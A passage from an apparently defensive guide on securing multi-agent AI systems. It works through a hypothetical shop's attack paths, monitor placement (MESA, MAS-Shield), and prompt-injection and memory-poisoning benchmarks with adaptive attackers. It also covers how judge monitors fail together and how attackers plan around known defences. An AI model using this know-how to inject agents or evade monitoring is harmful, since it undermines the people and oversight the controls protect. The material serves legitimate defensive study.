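The cheapest set of controls may include a change that the organisation can't make. Ngo notes that most optimisation methods assume someone already knows which permissions are safe to remove, although finding out takes a lot of manual work. One of Ngo's programs therefore shows an administrator one open attack path at a time and asks them to pick a connection on it to remove. This repeats until no path remains or the administrator reaches the question limit. If the shop's contracts let suppliers edit articles without approval, b is unavailable and {c, e} is the only minimal cut set left.

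### Budgets that can't close every path

If the shop can spend only 3, {c, d} blocks the most paths. It costs 2 and leaves only P5 open. Whether that is a good result depends on how attackers respond.

If attackers don't respond to the controls, the shop should prevent as much expected loss as it can. Suppose that P1 accounts for 45% of the expected loss, P2 for 10%, P3 for 35%, and P4 and P5 for 5% each. Then {c, d} prevents 95% of it. In *Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs*, Stan, Bitton and colleagues (2019) take this approach on graphs from MulVAL. They add up likelihood times damage over all paths and search for the affordable set of countermeasures that leaves the smallest total. Redrawing the graph for every set they try would take too long, so they record in advance which countermeasures would remove each risk.

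An attacker who responds will look for the best route still open. Malacaria and Zhang measure the risk of a set of controls s by that route alone:

R(s) = max over paths of the product of p(step, s).

Here p(step, s) is the chance that the attacker gets through a step with s installed. It starts at 1, and each control on the step multiplies it by a number below 1. The solver takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so finding the attacker's best route becomes a shortest-path problem. Like the risk scores in ATAG, the formula assumes that steps and controls fail independently.

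By this measure, {c, d} achieves nothing, because P5 is still open and R is still 1. The two measures differ so much because they rest on opposite assumptions about attackers. Customers can't edit articles, so {c, d} stops everyone who can only file tickets. But a dishonest supplier who would have used P2 or P4 can switch to P5. Suppliers' paths account for 20% of the expected loss, so the remaining loss could be as high as 20%, rather than 5%, if P5 works as well for them as the blocked paths.

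The worst-path measure also affects what to buy next. Suppose the shop installs {c, e} and each control lets through 10% of attacks. Adding a improves P1 and P3 but leaves P2 at 10%, so R doesn't change. R falls to 1% only if the shop also adds b, which gives every path two controls and brings the total cost to 9. A defender who judged each purchase separately would buy neither a nor b, because neither lowers R on its own.

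### Ranking channels with MESA

These methods need a list of attack paths, or at least an estimate of how likely attacks are to succeed, and teams with many agents may have neither. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks the channels between agents without attack data. A channel is a one-way connection through which one agent sends messages to another. The ranking is meant for controls that are too expensive to run on every channel, such as a model that checks each message.

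MESA combines eight features. Six come from the diagram of who can write to whom, and two from running the system on ordinary tasks.

| Feature | What it measures | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | Share of shortest routes between agents that use the channel | More risk |
| Bottleneck | How long the detour is without the channel | More risk |
| Bridge | Whether no detour exists | More risk |
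| Endpoint centrality | Connections of the busier of the two agents | Less risk |
| Sender's out-degree | How many agents the sender writes to | Less risk |
| Receiver's in-degree | How many agents write to the receiver | Less risk |
| Ablation | Fall in accuracy when the channel is removed | More risk |
| Masking | Fall in accuracy when its messages contain only filler | More risk |

Well-connected agents count as less risky because they have more chances to compare one message with another. MESA ranks the channels on each feature from 0 to 1, reverses the ranks where a high value suggests less risk, and takes the average:

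MESA(channel) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8.

The bridge feature is either 0 or 1. Li and colleagues tried three more features and dropped them. One was meant to measure whether the receiver could find the same information elsewhere, but it mostly reflected how many other messages the receiver had. They also tried learning the weights from attack results, but equal weights gave a slightly better ranking on new systems.

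The main test used a team of five customer-service agents that decides on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. Each handles one of five areas (the customer, the database, the shop's policy, the transaction or supervision) and has only the records or authority its job requires. The researchers also tested a software team and a group of identical agents that debate a question. Across the study, they connected the agents in eight layouts, including a chain, a ring, a hub and two random graphs, and used five open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The ranking results come from three of the smaller models and five of the layouts.

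Researchers measured how much each channel mattered by replacing its messages with plausible but false information and letting the rest of the system run normally. They counted an attack as successful if it turned a correct result into a wrong one. In one example, a false report from the database agent changed a refund decision from "deny" to "approve". In customer service, the most vulnerable 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

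This table gives the share of successful attacks that began on the selected channels.

| How the defender selects channels | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| By the six diagram features | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| By MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

A perfect ranking, made with knowledge of the attack results, would have covered 39.6% with a tenth of the channels, so MESA came fairly close. Ranking channels from the diagram alone was hardly better than chance. Almost all the benefit came from removing or masking channels during ordinary tasks.

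Random selection covers more than 10% because the budget rounds up to a whole channel, and in a chain with only four channels, one channel is 25%. Averaged over the five layouts, the "10%" budget selects about 16% of the channels. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all select the same number of channels, but a team with hundreds of channels shouldn't expect a tenth of them to cover a third of its attacks.

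### The detector as the limit

Covering an attack means only watching the channel where it starts. To find out how many attacks this would stop, the researchers added a detector that checks whether a message agrees with what the receiver knows from other sources. If the message doesn't agree, the system replaces it with a neutral placeholder and continues.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented (95% interval) | Accuracy without attacks | Detector calls |
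|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, at random | 14.0% (0.1–29.4%) | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| 20%, by MESA | 32.2% (21.0–44.2%) | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| 40%, by MESA | 33.1% (17.7–47.7%) | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All | 34.0% (15.6–53.5%) | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring every channel with the detector prevented only 34.0% of attacks, so better placement could not have prevented the other 66%. A perfect ranking would have added little to MESA's 32.2%, whereas a better detector might have added a lot. The intervals are wide and overlap because this test covered only ten combinations of model and layout, but the conclusion holds across most of the range.

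The detector may be weakest on the channels that matter most, because when a channel is the receiver's only source for a fact, the detector has little to compare the message with. In the shop, the payments agent learns that a manager has approved a refund only from the case summary, so a detector that looked for contradictions would probably find none. Control d avoids this problem by checking the staff system.

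Monitoring important channels also reduces the agents' accuracy more. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of honest messages wherever it ran, but accuracy was about four points lower with the channels MESA selected than with randomly selected ones, for almost the same number of checks. Blocking an honest message does more harm when the agents depend on it, so a defender can't estimate lost utility from the number of monitored channels alone.

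### Why the advantage fades in redundant systems

In the software team, every agent sees the same task description, so an agent that receives a false message can compare it with the original instructions. Selecting channels with MESA in this team covered only 1.2 percentage points more attacks than selecting them at random. The debating agents all see the question, and attacks on them succeeded no more than about 7% of the time on average. MESA also had little success ranking channels in the random graphs, which offer several routes between agents.

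Redundancy therefore improves security but makes prioritising less useful. Customer service is the opposite case, because each agent holds facts the others lack. The shop could add some redundancy by letting the payments agent look up the order directly, which would make a false case summary less harmful.

The shop is too small to benefit from MESA because it has only one channel between agents, the handoff, so there is nothing to rank. MESA would also miss P1, P2 and P5, which don't use the handoff. Li and colleagues say that tool outputs and retrieved documents need separate defences, and they didn't test leaks. A company with dozens of agents could use MESA to decide which handoffs deserve an expensive check, but only after mapping the paths that enter through documents and tools.

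### How damaging and how reachable

A high MESA score means that false information on a channel would do a lot of damage, whether or not an attacker can put it there. For a given attacker, the expected harm is roughly

chance of reaching the channel × chance of harm once there × size of the harm.

The researchers sorted the customer-service channels by the access an attacker would need. Any customer can influence the customer-facing agent's messages. Influencing the database agent's messages takes write access to customer records, and influencing the policy agent's takes write access to the company's curated documents. Attacking internal messages takes a compromised agent or control of the network between agents. In the ring layout, attacks on internal channels succeeded about 70% of the time. Attacks through the customer-facing and database agents are much easier to carry out and succeeded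 5–18% of the time. The database agent's messages were the more dangerous of the two, because other agents treated them as facts but were more sceptical of what customers said.

MESA helped less when the test included only channels that an attacker could realistically reach. Attack success fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub layout and from 5% to 3% in the chain, but didn't change in the hybrid, ring or mesh layouts. A defender who protects the most damaging channels first may therefore spend most of the budget blocking attacks that few people can carry out.

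However, an attacker doesn't need direct access to an internal channel if an agent will pass the attacker's message on, as the support agent does on P3. The defender should estimate reachability along the whole path, starting from where outsiders can write.

### Selecting critical agents with MAS-Shield

*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) selects agents, rather than channels, to check. It scores each agent by adding its number of connections, the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its closeness to the other agents, after adjusting all three to a common scale. The system then audits the highest-scoring 30%.

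For each audited output, three small models judge whether it can proceed. If any model rejects it, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote. When the panel finds an error, the system traces the error back through the agents that supplied the information. The researchers tested this with six working agents, one of them malicious. These are the accuracy figures on a set of common-sense questions.

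| Layout | Attack, no defence | Random agents audited | Selected agents audited | All agents audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Ring | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Fully connected | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Star | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Tree | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |

Choosing which agents to audit helped most in the star network, where one agent is at the centre. It made almost no difference in the ring and the fully connected group, where all agents have similar positions. This agrees with MESA's results on redundancy. Even in the star, auditing random agents recovered 17 points, and choosing them well added only 5 more.

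They also had an easier job than the shop's controls would. A capable model can often detect a wrong answer to a common-sense question, but it can't use general knowledge to check whether a manager approved a refund. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well those controls would catch false claims like those on P3 and P4.

MAS-Shield gives well-connected agents higher priority because their errors can spread further, whereas in MESA more connections lower a channel's risk because the agents have more messages to compare. Both effects are plausible, so a diagram alone may not show which agents or channels matter. MESA performed poorly with diagram features alone, which is a reason to test a ranking like MAS-Shield's on the actual system before relying on it.

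Without an attack, MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time, compared with 48.0% for a majority-voting system. Much of the time saved comes from using small models first, which a defender could do without ranking anything. The small models alone wrongly flagged 11–13% of cases when there was no attack, and the larger panel reduced this to 2–3%.

### Attackers who know the placement

Attackers can also use a ranking to choose their targets. When Li and colleagues let an attacker corrupt two channels, attacks succeeded 48% of the time on the two channels with the highest MESA scores and 35% of the time on two chosen at random. They recommend treating the ranking as sensitive. Secrecy is weak protection, though, because an attacker who knows how the agents are connected and what tasks they do could calculate a similar ranking.

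An attacker who also knows which channels the defender protects can use the unprotected ones. The researchers tested this with a defender who could protect two channels and an attacker who could corrupt three.

| How the defender chooses two channels | Success of an attacker who knows only the ranking | Success of an attacker who plans around the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
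| Two at random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Two at random from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |

The better-informed attacker knows exactly which channels are protected when the defender's choice is fixed, but knows only how the defender chooses when the choice is random. Choosing randomly from the top four options reduced this attacker's success from 58.3% to 47.8%, but slightly increased the less informed attacker's success. Choosing randomly from the top three did not help because the choice was too predictable.

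Almost half the attacks still succeeded, partly because the test favoured the attacker. It used only the chain, ring and hub layouts. In a chain with four channels, an attacker who corrupts three always hits at least one that is unprotected. The averages come from just six combinations of layout and model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues explain when randomising can help at all. Suppose there are two routes to a target and the defender has one perfect sensor. If the sensor never moves, an attacker who knows its position takes the other route and always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin before each attack and hides the result, the attacker gets caught half the time. But if the attacker can see where the sensor is before choosing a route, the coin toss is useless. In general, when the attacker sees the actual placement z,

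defender's expected result = Σ (probability of z × result of z) ≤ result of the best z.

If the attacker can see which controls are on before attacking, choosing placements at random does no better on average than the best fixed placement, so the defender might as well use that one every time. Finding it is a hard problem even when all sensors are perfect and cost the same. People attacking agents can often look first. Someone who can file 50 tickets may learn from the replies which checks are on, so a defender who randomizes would have to choose again for every ticket.

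The shop doesn't need to hide c or e. Both rules are quick enough to run on every email and refund, and knowing them doesn't help an attacker whose address isn't approved or whose order isn't due a refund. Random selection suits checks that take too much work to run every time, such as having a staff member read the full history of a refund.

### Asking a language model to choose

A team without an optimisation specialist might give the whole problem to a language model. Malacaria and Zhang tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on seven attack graphs based on real types of incident, including ransomware and the theft of card data from shops. The smallest graph had 6 nodes and 5 controls, and the largest had 30 nodes, 44 paths and 17 controls. Each model received the graph, the costs and several budgets, and chose a set of controls for each budget.

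The models' choices were close to the best possible on the four simplest graphs but fell clearly short on the larger ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the solver had a number for each control's effectiveness and the models had only labels such as "high" or "medium". On average, the models' choices also received better ratings than those made by two simple rules: choosing the most effective controls first and choosing those that cover the most steps.

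Language models were less reliable as judges of other people's choices. Four models rated sets of controls from 1 to 6 without knowing who had chosen them. The optimal sets averaged 4.82, and deliberately poor ones averaged 1.76. When the researchers labelled the poor sets "optimal defender", their average rose to 3.44. When the instructions asked for numerical scores and didn't mention reducing risk, the mislabelled sets outscored the optimal ones in 71% of cases. A supplier's description of its own product could well have a similar effect, so a team should remove names and sales language before asking a model to compare options.

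The judges also depended on seeing the graph. Without it, and with neutral names for the controls, they gave their highest ratings to sets that simply contained the most effective controls. This is a natural mistake when the question doesn't include which path each control is on.

The models did better when they wrote a program to solve the problem. On 36 random graphs with 10 to 90 nodes, the programs found an optimal set whenever they finished. ChatGPT's program exceeded the 25-minute limit on one graph and Gemini's on seven, while those from Claude and Grok always finished. On the larger graphs, those two typically took about eight times as long as the specialist solver, which is acceptable for a choice that a team makes a few times a year. Newer models would probably choose better without a program too, but the team can rerun a program whenever a cost changes or someone finds another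 path.

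## Testing whether the chosen controls close the paths

The shop's cheapest set, {c, e}, closes all five paths on paper. This assumes that the map is complete and that both controls work as described. The shop can check both assumptions by attacking its own agents with the controls switched on.

### Path closure and average success

Path closure means that no route to a protected outcome remains. Blocking one step doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker may have another way to reach the same outcome. Security tests usually report an attack success rate averaged over many attempts rather than path closure.

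Suppose the shop installs c and e and attacks each path 100 times, with these invented results.

| Path | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Attackers choose their path, so the relevant figure is the 20% on the worst path rather than the 4% average. Malacaria and Zhang's measure of risk also uses the worst path.

Adding tests of five more paths that the shop had already closed would halve the average to 2% without making the shop any safer.

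The 20% success rate may understate the risk. Suppose a fifth of the shop's products are missing from the new table of refund terms, and a programmer made the gate use the knowledge-base article for those. One attack in five worked because the test picked products at random, but a supplier who picks a missing product would succeed every time. In that case P5 is open, and the shop should make the gate refuse any refund whose terms aren't in the table.

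The zeros also need care. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who filed 50 tickets would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Testing alone therefore can't establish closure. The better argument starts from the design: a refund can't go to a stranger if the gate takes the account from the order and the payment service accepts requests only from the gate. The tests then look for places where the real system doesn't match the design, such as the missing products.

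### Weak links in tool manifests

A gate depends on someone getting many small entries right. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) studies this problem in tool manifests, the descriptions that ChainCaps and similar systems use to decide where each tool's data may go.

Evaluations of these systems usually report per-attack blocking, the share of attacks that the manifests stop. Karunanithi instead tests every confidential source in a catalog of tools and counts the catalog as vulnerable if data from even one source can get out. If M policies are each wrong with probability p, independently, then

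per-attack blocking = 1 − p,
chance that the catalog is vulnerable = 1 − (1 − p)^M.

Only the second figure rises with the size of the catalog. To test whether real enforcement software does better than the formula, Karunanithi generated catalogs in which 30% of the tools held confidential data. Each of those tools had an 8% chance of a manifest that wrongly let its data out. The test tried to send data from every confidential source to an outside web address through up to two other tools.

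| Tools in the catalog | Confidential sources | Attacks blocked | Catalogs with at least one hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 100 | 30 | 92% | 91% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% |

Each row covers 2,000 generated catalogs. The last column matches what the formula predicts, so ChainCaps's narrowing of permissions along a chain gave no extra protection. The open-source version of APPA made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 test paths that Karunanithi ran through both.

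The formula can also be turned round to give the error rate that a defender can tolerate. For a chance of at most ε that the catalog is vulnerable,

p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/M) ≈ ε/M.

With 60 independent policies and a target of 5%, each policy may be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Karunanithi had 15 language models write manifests and found that the errors clustered, with some models making many and others none. At the level of clustering seen when the models had the organisation's policy, a 200-tool catalog behaved as if it contained about five independent decisions instead of 60. This clustering reduced the chance of a hole from 99% to 35%, but each vulnerable catalog had about 14 faulty sources instead of about five.

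The same 15 models then wrote manifests for 114 real tools from four services, including GitHub and Sentry. When the models worked only from the tools' descriptions, their manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, but 9 of the 15 catalogs let at least one attack through. That number fell to 6 when the models had a written policy to follow. One of the strongest models made a single mistake, which let 1 of 93 attacks through.

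The result also depends on which exits the test tries. Many of the models' mistakes let data out by email or in a file. When Karunanithi gave the generated catalogs a similar mix of mistakes, a test that tried only web addresses found holes in 30% of the 200-tool catalogs, while a test that tried every exit found holes in 99%.

A hole in a catalog leads to a theft only if an attacker finds it and gets an agent to use it, and Karunanithi didn't measure how often that would happen. Also, 12 of the 15 models were small ones that run on a local machine. But the arithmetic still applies to the shop. If the table of refund terms should cover 300 products and each has an independent 1% chance of being missing, there is a 95% chance that at least one is missing.

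### What a claim of protection should state

Yang and colleagues, who surveyed attacks on multi-agent systems, propose that anyone who claims a defence works should state five things, which together form a "defence contract". The contract for control e might read as follows.

| Part | What it has to state | Control e |
|---|---|---|
| Path target | The harm and the part of the path that the defence must interrupt | False refunds on P3, P4 and P5, at the call to the refund function |
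| Observation | What the defender can observe | The order, the sum and the account, but not the text that prompted the call |
| Intervention | What the defender can change, and when | Refuses the refund before any money moves |
| Trust boundary | What has to remain trustworthy | The order database, the table of terms, the gate and the payment service |
| Recovery | What can be repaired if the defence fails | Staff can try to reclaim the money, and must find and remove the false text |

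Writing out the contract reveals risks that a success rate does not. The trust boundary for e includes anyone who can edit the table of terms, so the tests should include a stolen staff account. The recovery row shows that blocking a refund on P5 leaves the poisoned article in the knowledge base, where it can still distort the support agent's replies.

Yang and colleagues conclude that "local protection does not imply path closure". An attack can enter by one route, persist in memory and gain authority in a handoff, so a defence that blocks one of these transitions may leave another way to the same harm. They also found that researchers have tested prevention much more than recovery, which includes removing the copies an attack leaves behind.

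Their audit of 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems found several things missing:

- **Defences.** 42 works tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of those also tested a defence.
- **Comparisons with one agent.** 21 works studied failures that a single agent could also suffer. Only six ran the single-agent version, so the other 15 can't show whether having several agents made any difference.
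- **Causes.** 20 works recorded everything the agents did, but only one turned the record into an explicit graph of which event depended on which.
- **Change.** 42 works kept the same agents throughout, and the other two allowed agents to create new ones only to a limited extent.

Uncertainty about what caused an agent's action affects where a defender puts controls. A log may show that the payments agent read a certain article and then requested a refund, but the agent might have requested the same refund anyway. Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with one element changed. The shop could restore the original article, replay the run, and see whether the refund amount changes.

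### AgentDojo and its successors

Most of the success rates for defences against injection come from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a different account. The agent runs its normal loop with simulated tools. The benchmark then checks the final state to measure the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

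Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo makes some defences look more usable than they are. An agent can plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks completely in advance, so a defence loses little by forbidding any change of plan. AgentDojo's documents also contain few legitimate instructions, so a defence can ignore every instruction it finds. Real work involves many legitimate instructions, such as one on a checkout page to log in before buying.

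AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Some results for GPT-4o follow.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
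| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63% | 31% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters what the agent reads | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 10% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30% | 1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with a policy that it updates | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance | 0% | 0% |

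No defence in the table was both safe and useful. The best compromise was MetaSecAlign, a separate model, which completed 55% of tasks and let through 9% of attacks. However, the attacks in AgentDyn all use one well-known template. AgentDyn uses somewhat older models for its main comparison because newer ones have probably seen that template in training.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed template with an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites its injections over six rounds. The attacker is told only how often each injection worked, not which defence is running. On AgentDojo's tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the target, this raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28% against the filter PIGuard, from 13% to 33% against another filter, DataFilter, and from 3% to 6% against DRIFT.

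Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the user leaves for outside content to determine. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and recipient open, and "do everything on my to-do list at this address" leaves the action itself open. PIGuard let through 17% of attacks on fully specified tasks and 54% on tasks with an open action. In the to-do list example, the attacker's text can pass as another item, so it doesn't need to look like an instruction to the agent. The shop's support agent takes its tasks from tickets, so the 54% figure is more relevant for a filter like a.

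Defences that limit actions held up better. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success rates at or below 11% in all three groups, and Progent and ROPE reduced completed tasks by no more than 7 percentage points. ROPE, which some of the AutoDojo researchers also designed, accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value to the user. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models. These are the best results on AgentDojo's relatively simple tasks, and Progent's collapse on AgentDyn shows that they may not carry over to open-ended work.

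The fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a low success rate on that model isn't evidence that a defence works.

Test results also depend on where the attack enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the text 9% of the time in the output and 75% of the time in the description, while GPT-4.1 obeyed it 55% of the time in the output and 7% in the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among 13 models, the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other. Testing only outputs missed little for a typical model (a median of 1.4 percentage points), but a defender can't know in advance which models are the exceptions.

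### Tests that cover memory and handoffs

AgentDojo tests each attack within one session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that testing for poisoned memory requires measuring both whether the agent stores the attacker's text and whether that text changes a later session. Its benchmark, MPBench, measures both. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries, got its text into memory 98% of the time but reached its goal 77% of the time. A defender who measured only the later harm wouldn't know whether an attack was blocked when the agent wrote to memory or when it read from it.

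*Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, so a good AgentDojo score is weak evidence of how well an agent with memory resists attack. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests memory poisoning in a sandbox using artificial histories. The taxonomy also describes AgentLAB, which has 644 cases covering five kinds of long attack, including memory poisoning.

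*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) comes closest to combining the families of attack. In its tests, eight agents, three of them malicious, exchange messages and retrieve memories over three rounds. The main metrics count how often honest agents retrieve poisoned memory and then fail their task, and how many tasks still get enough correct answers. They don't measure whether an agent used authority that nobody had given it, which is the harm on the shop's P3. A test of retrieval, memory and delegation together would have to follow one false claim from an article into a stored note, through a handoff and into a payment. None of these benchmarks does that, so a defender has to write such cases for their own system.

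### Attacker-aware measures

Dehghantanha proposes measures that a defender can calculate from an agent's logs and from incident records. Besides privilege escalation distance, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action rate | scenarios with a policy violation ÷ all scenarios |
| Policy adherence rate | actions that comply with policy ÷ all actions |
| Out-of-role action rate | actions outside the agent's role contract ÷ all actions |
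| Retrieval risk score | Σ α(i) × r(i) |
| Time to contain | time of containment − time the incident started |
| Patch half-life | smallest Δt for which N(t₀ + Δt) = ½ N(t₀) |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | expected value of Σ c(aₜ), for t from 1 to T |

In the retrieval risk score, r(i) is the risk of document i and α(i) is how much the agent relies on it. The α values sum to 1. N(t) is the number of systems still vulnerable to a known flaw at time t. The last measure sums the cost c of each action aₜ that an attacker provokes over a period T.

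The choice of denominator can make the same results look much better or worse. Suppose the shop runs 100 attack scenarios with ten actions in each, and 20 of them end in one false refund. The unsafe action rate is 20% because it is calculated per scenario, but the policy adherence rate is 98% because 980 of the 1,000 actions followed policy. The out-of-role rate would be zero if the payments agent's role contract says only that it may issue refunds, because that wording doesn't exclude false ones. Of the three, the shop should rely on the unsafe action rate and calculate it separately for each path.

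The retrieval risk score has a similar weakness because it is an average. If the agent relies equally on one certainly malicious article and nine harmless ones, the score is only 0.1. The shop would do better to use the highest risk among the articles.

Time to contain is a useful measure because stopping an incident sooner limits the damage, even from paths that nobody has found. Dehghantanha suggests measuring it with drills in which staff start a harmless incident and time how long it takes to stop. For the shop, the loss from an unknown path to the refund function is roughly the number of false refunds per hour, multiplied by their average size and by the time to contain in hours.

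Dehghantanha also recommends running each case several times and counting the case as a success for the attacker if any run succeeds. If each run on P5 used a randomly chosen product, the 20% success rate per run would give an attacker about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten runs, which better represents someone who keeps trying.

### Attacking every path and removing controls

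The shop can now test its chosen controls in a copy of the system with invented customers and a dummy payment service. It should decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack, then check the mail server and payment records to see whether one occurred. The agent's own account of what it did isn't good evidence, and neither is an assessment by the same model.

The testers first attack all five paths with every control off. If an attack fails at this stage, its failure with the controls on doesn't show that the controls work. Attacks will often fail at this stage against a recent model that resists injection well. The testers can then replace the model with a simple program that follows every instruction it reads, or send the harmful call directly to the gate. This tests whether c and e still work when the model fails to resist an injection.

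Next they switch on the whole set and attack every path again, then repeat with each control off in turn. The contribution of control j on path i is

success rate on path i without j − success rate on path i with every control on.

With controls c and e in place, switching off c should open P1 and P2, and switching off e should open the other three paths. If P1 stays closed without c, something else is blocking the attack, and the shop needs to find out what. It may be the model's resistance, which could disappear with the next version.

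Removing one control at a time gives misleading results when the controls overlap. In the double cover {a, b, c, e}, each path has two controls that close it, so removing any one control would leave every path closed, and that control would appear to contribute nothing. Testers also have to remove controls in pairs.

| Controls switched off | Paths that should open |
|---|---|
| Any one | None |
| a and b, or c and e | None |
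| a and c | P1 |
| b and c | P2 |
| a and e | P3 |
| b and e | P4 and P5 |

Any result that differs from this table is informative. For example, if P3 opens when only control e is off, then control a isn't catching false claims about managers' approval, and P3 never had two working controls.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) instead starts with an undefended model, adds each of two families of defence separately, and then tests both together with two extra controls. Adding a control to an undefended system measures what it can do alone, but a defender deciding what to cut from the budget needs to know what would be lost by removing it from the full set.

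Improving a control can help much more when it is tested alone than when it is tested with other controls. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* shows this for gates that judge agents' proposed actions. The study tested one set of written rules and four language models acting as judges on 560 actions that a gate should block. Adding rules for cloud services cut the share of actions the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the rules were combined with any three of the judges, the added rules caught nothing new, because the judges already caught those actions.

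### Testing pairs for common failure

The same study shows how to measure whether two controls fail together. Testers run the same attacks against both controls, then compare the share of attacks that both miss with the product of the two separate miss rates.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
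| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge helped far less than its accuracy suggested. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The study converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(share that both miss) ÷ ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and rules with a judge about 1.9 to 2.1, when a request for human review counted as a miss.

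Nobody in this study was trying to evade the gates, so the figures describe ordinary dangerous actions. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in one collection on subjects they weren't written for, which limits the value of their independence from the judge.

Some results depended on whether the researchers counted "send to a human" as a catch. One judge appeared to miss only 1.4% of the dangerous actions when these referrals counted, but 9.8% when they didn't. The shop should count a referral to staff as a catch only after testing whether the staff refuse the request.

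Attack texts won't reveal every common cause. The testers should also stop the gateway that runs c and e, load a faulty set of rules, and log in with one stolen staff account. With the gateway down, the mail server and the payment service should refuse every request. If the payment service still accepts the old finance credential, then paths P3, P4 and P5 are open whenever the gateway fails.

### Adaptive attackers and unmapped paths

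The tests so far use attacks that the shop had already thought of. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a defender should assume that fixed attacks overstate the effectiveness of any control that depends on recognising text. An automated search like AutoDojo's is cheap enough for a small team to run, and the testers should give it more feedback than a real customer would get.

Finding new paths takes a different kind of test. The shop can give a few people a customer account and a supplier account and tell them to leak a record or obtain a false refund, without showing them the map. Suppose one of them puts an instruction in an order's delivery note, which the support agent reads when it looks up the customer. This new path avoids both the ticket filter and the approval of articles, so {a, b} wouldn't close it. But it still has to end in an email or a refund, where c and e can stop it.

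Controls near the harm therefore tend to cover entrances missing from the map, and controls near the entrances tend to cover harms missing from it. If the shop later let the support agent issue gift vouchers, c and e wouldn't cover them, but a and b might still keep the attacker's text from reaching the agent. Whenever a tester succeeds by a new route, the shop should add that route to the map and recalculate the cut sets.

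### Utility, delay and retesting

The shop also needs to run ordinary work through the same system, including awkward cases. As in AgentDyn, these should include legitimate instructions from outside, such as a supplier's article telling customers to register a kettle before returning it. The results should show the share of tasks completed, the share sent to staff, and both the typical and the longest delays. A check that adds a millisecond to most refunds but two days to one in twenty adds little computing time on average, but the long waits are a serious problem for customers.

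These tests have to be repeated when a model, tool, permission or rule changes. Dehghantanha suggests automatically stopping a release if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points on any kind of attack, and gives 100 trials per kind as an example. That is too few to detect such a rise, because telling a 4% rate from a 2% rate by the usual statistical standards takes about 1,100 trials before the change and as many after it. If ordinary software enforces a rule, a single successful attack on it is enough reason to stop the release.

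A model can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports that in 50 of 112 batches, another version of a judge model answered requests meant for the version specified. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the field in the reply that names the model. The shop should record that field on every call and retest when it changes.

### Laboratory tests, red teams and incident records

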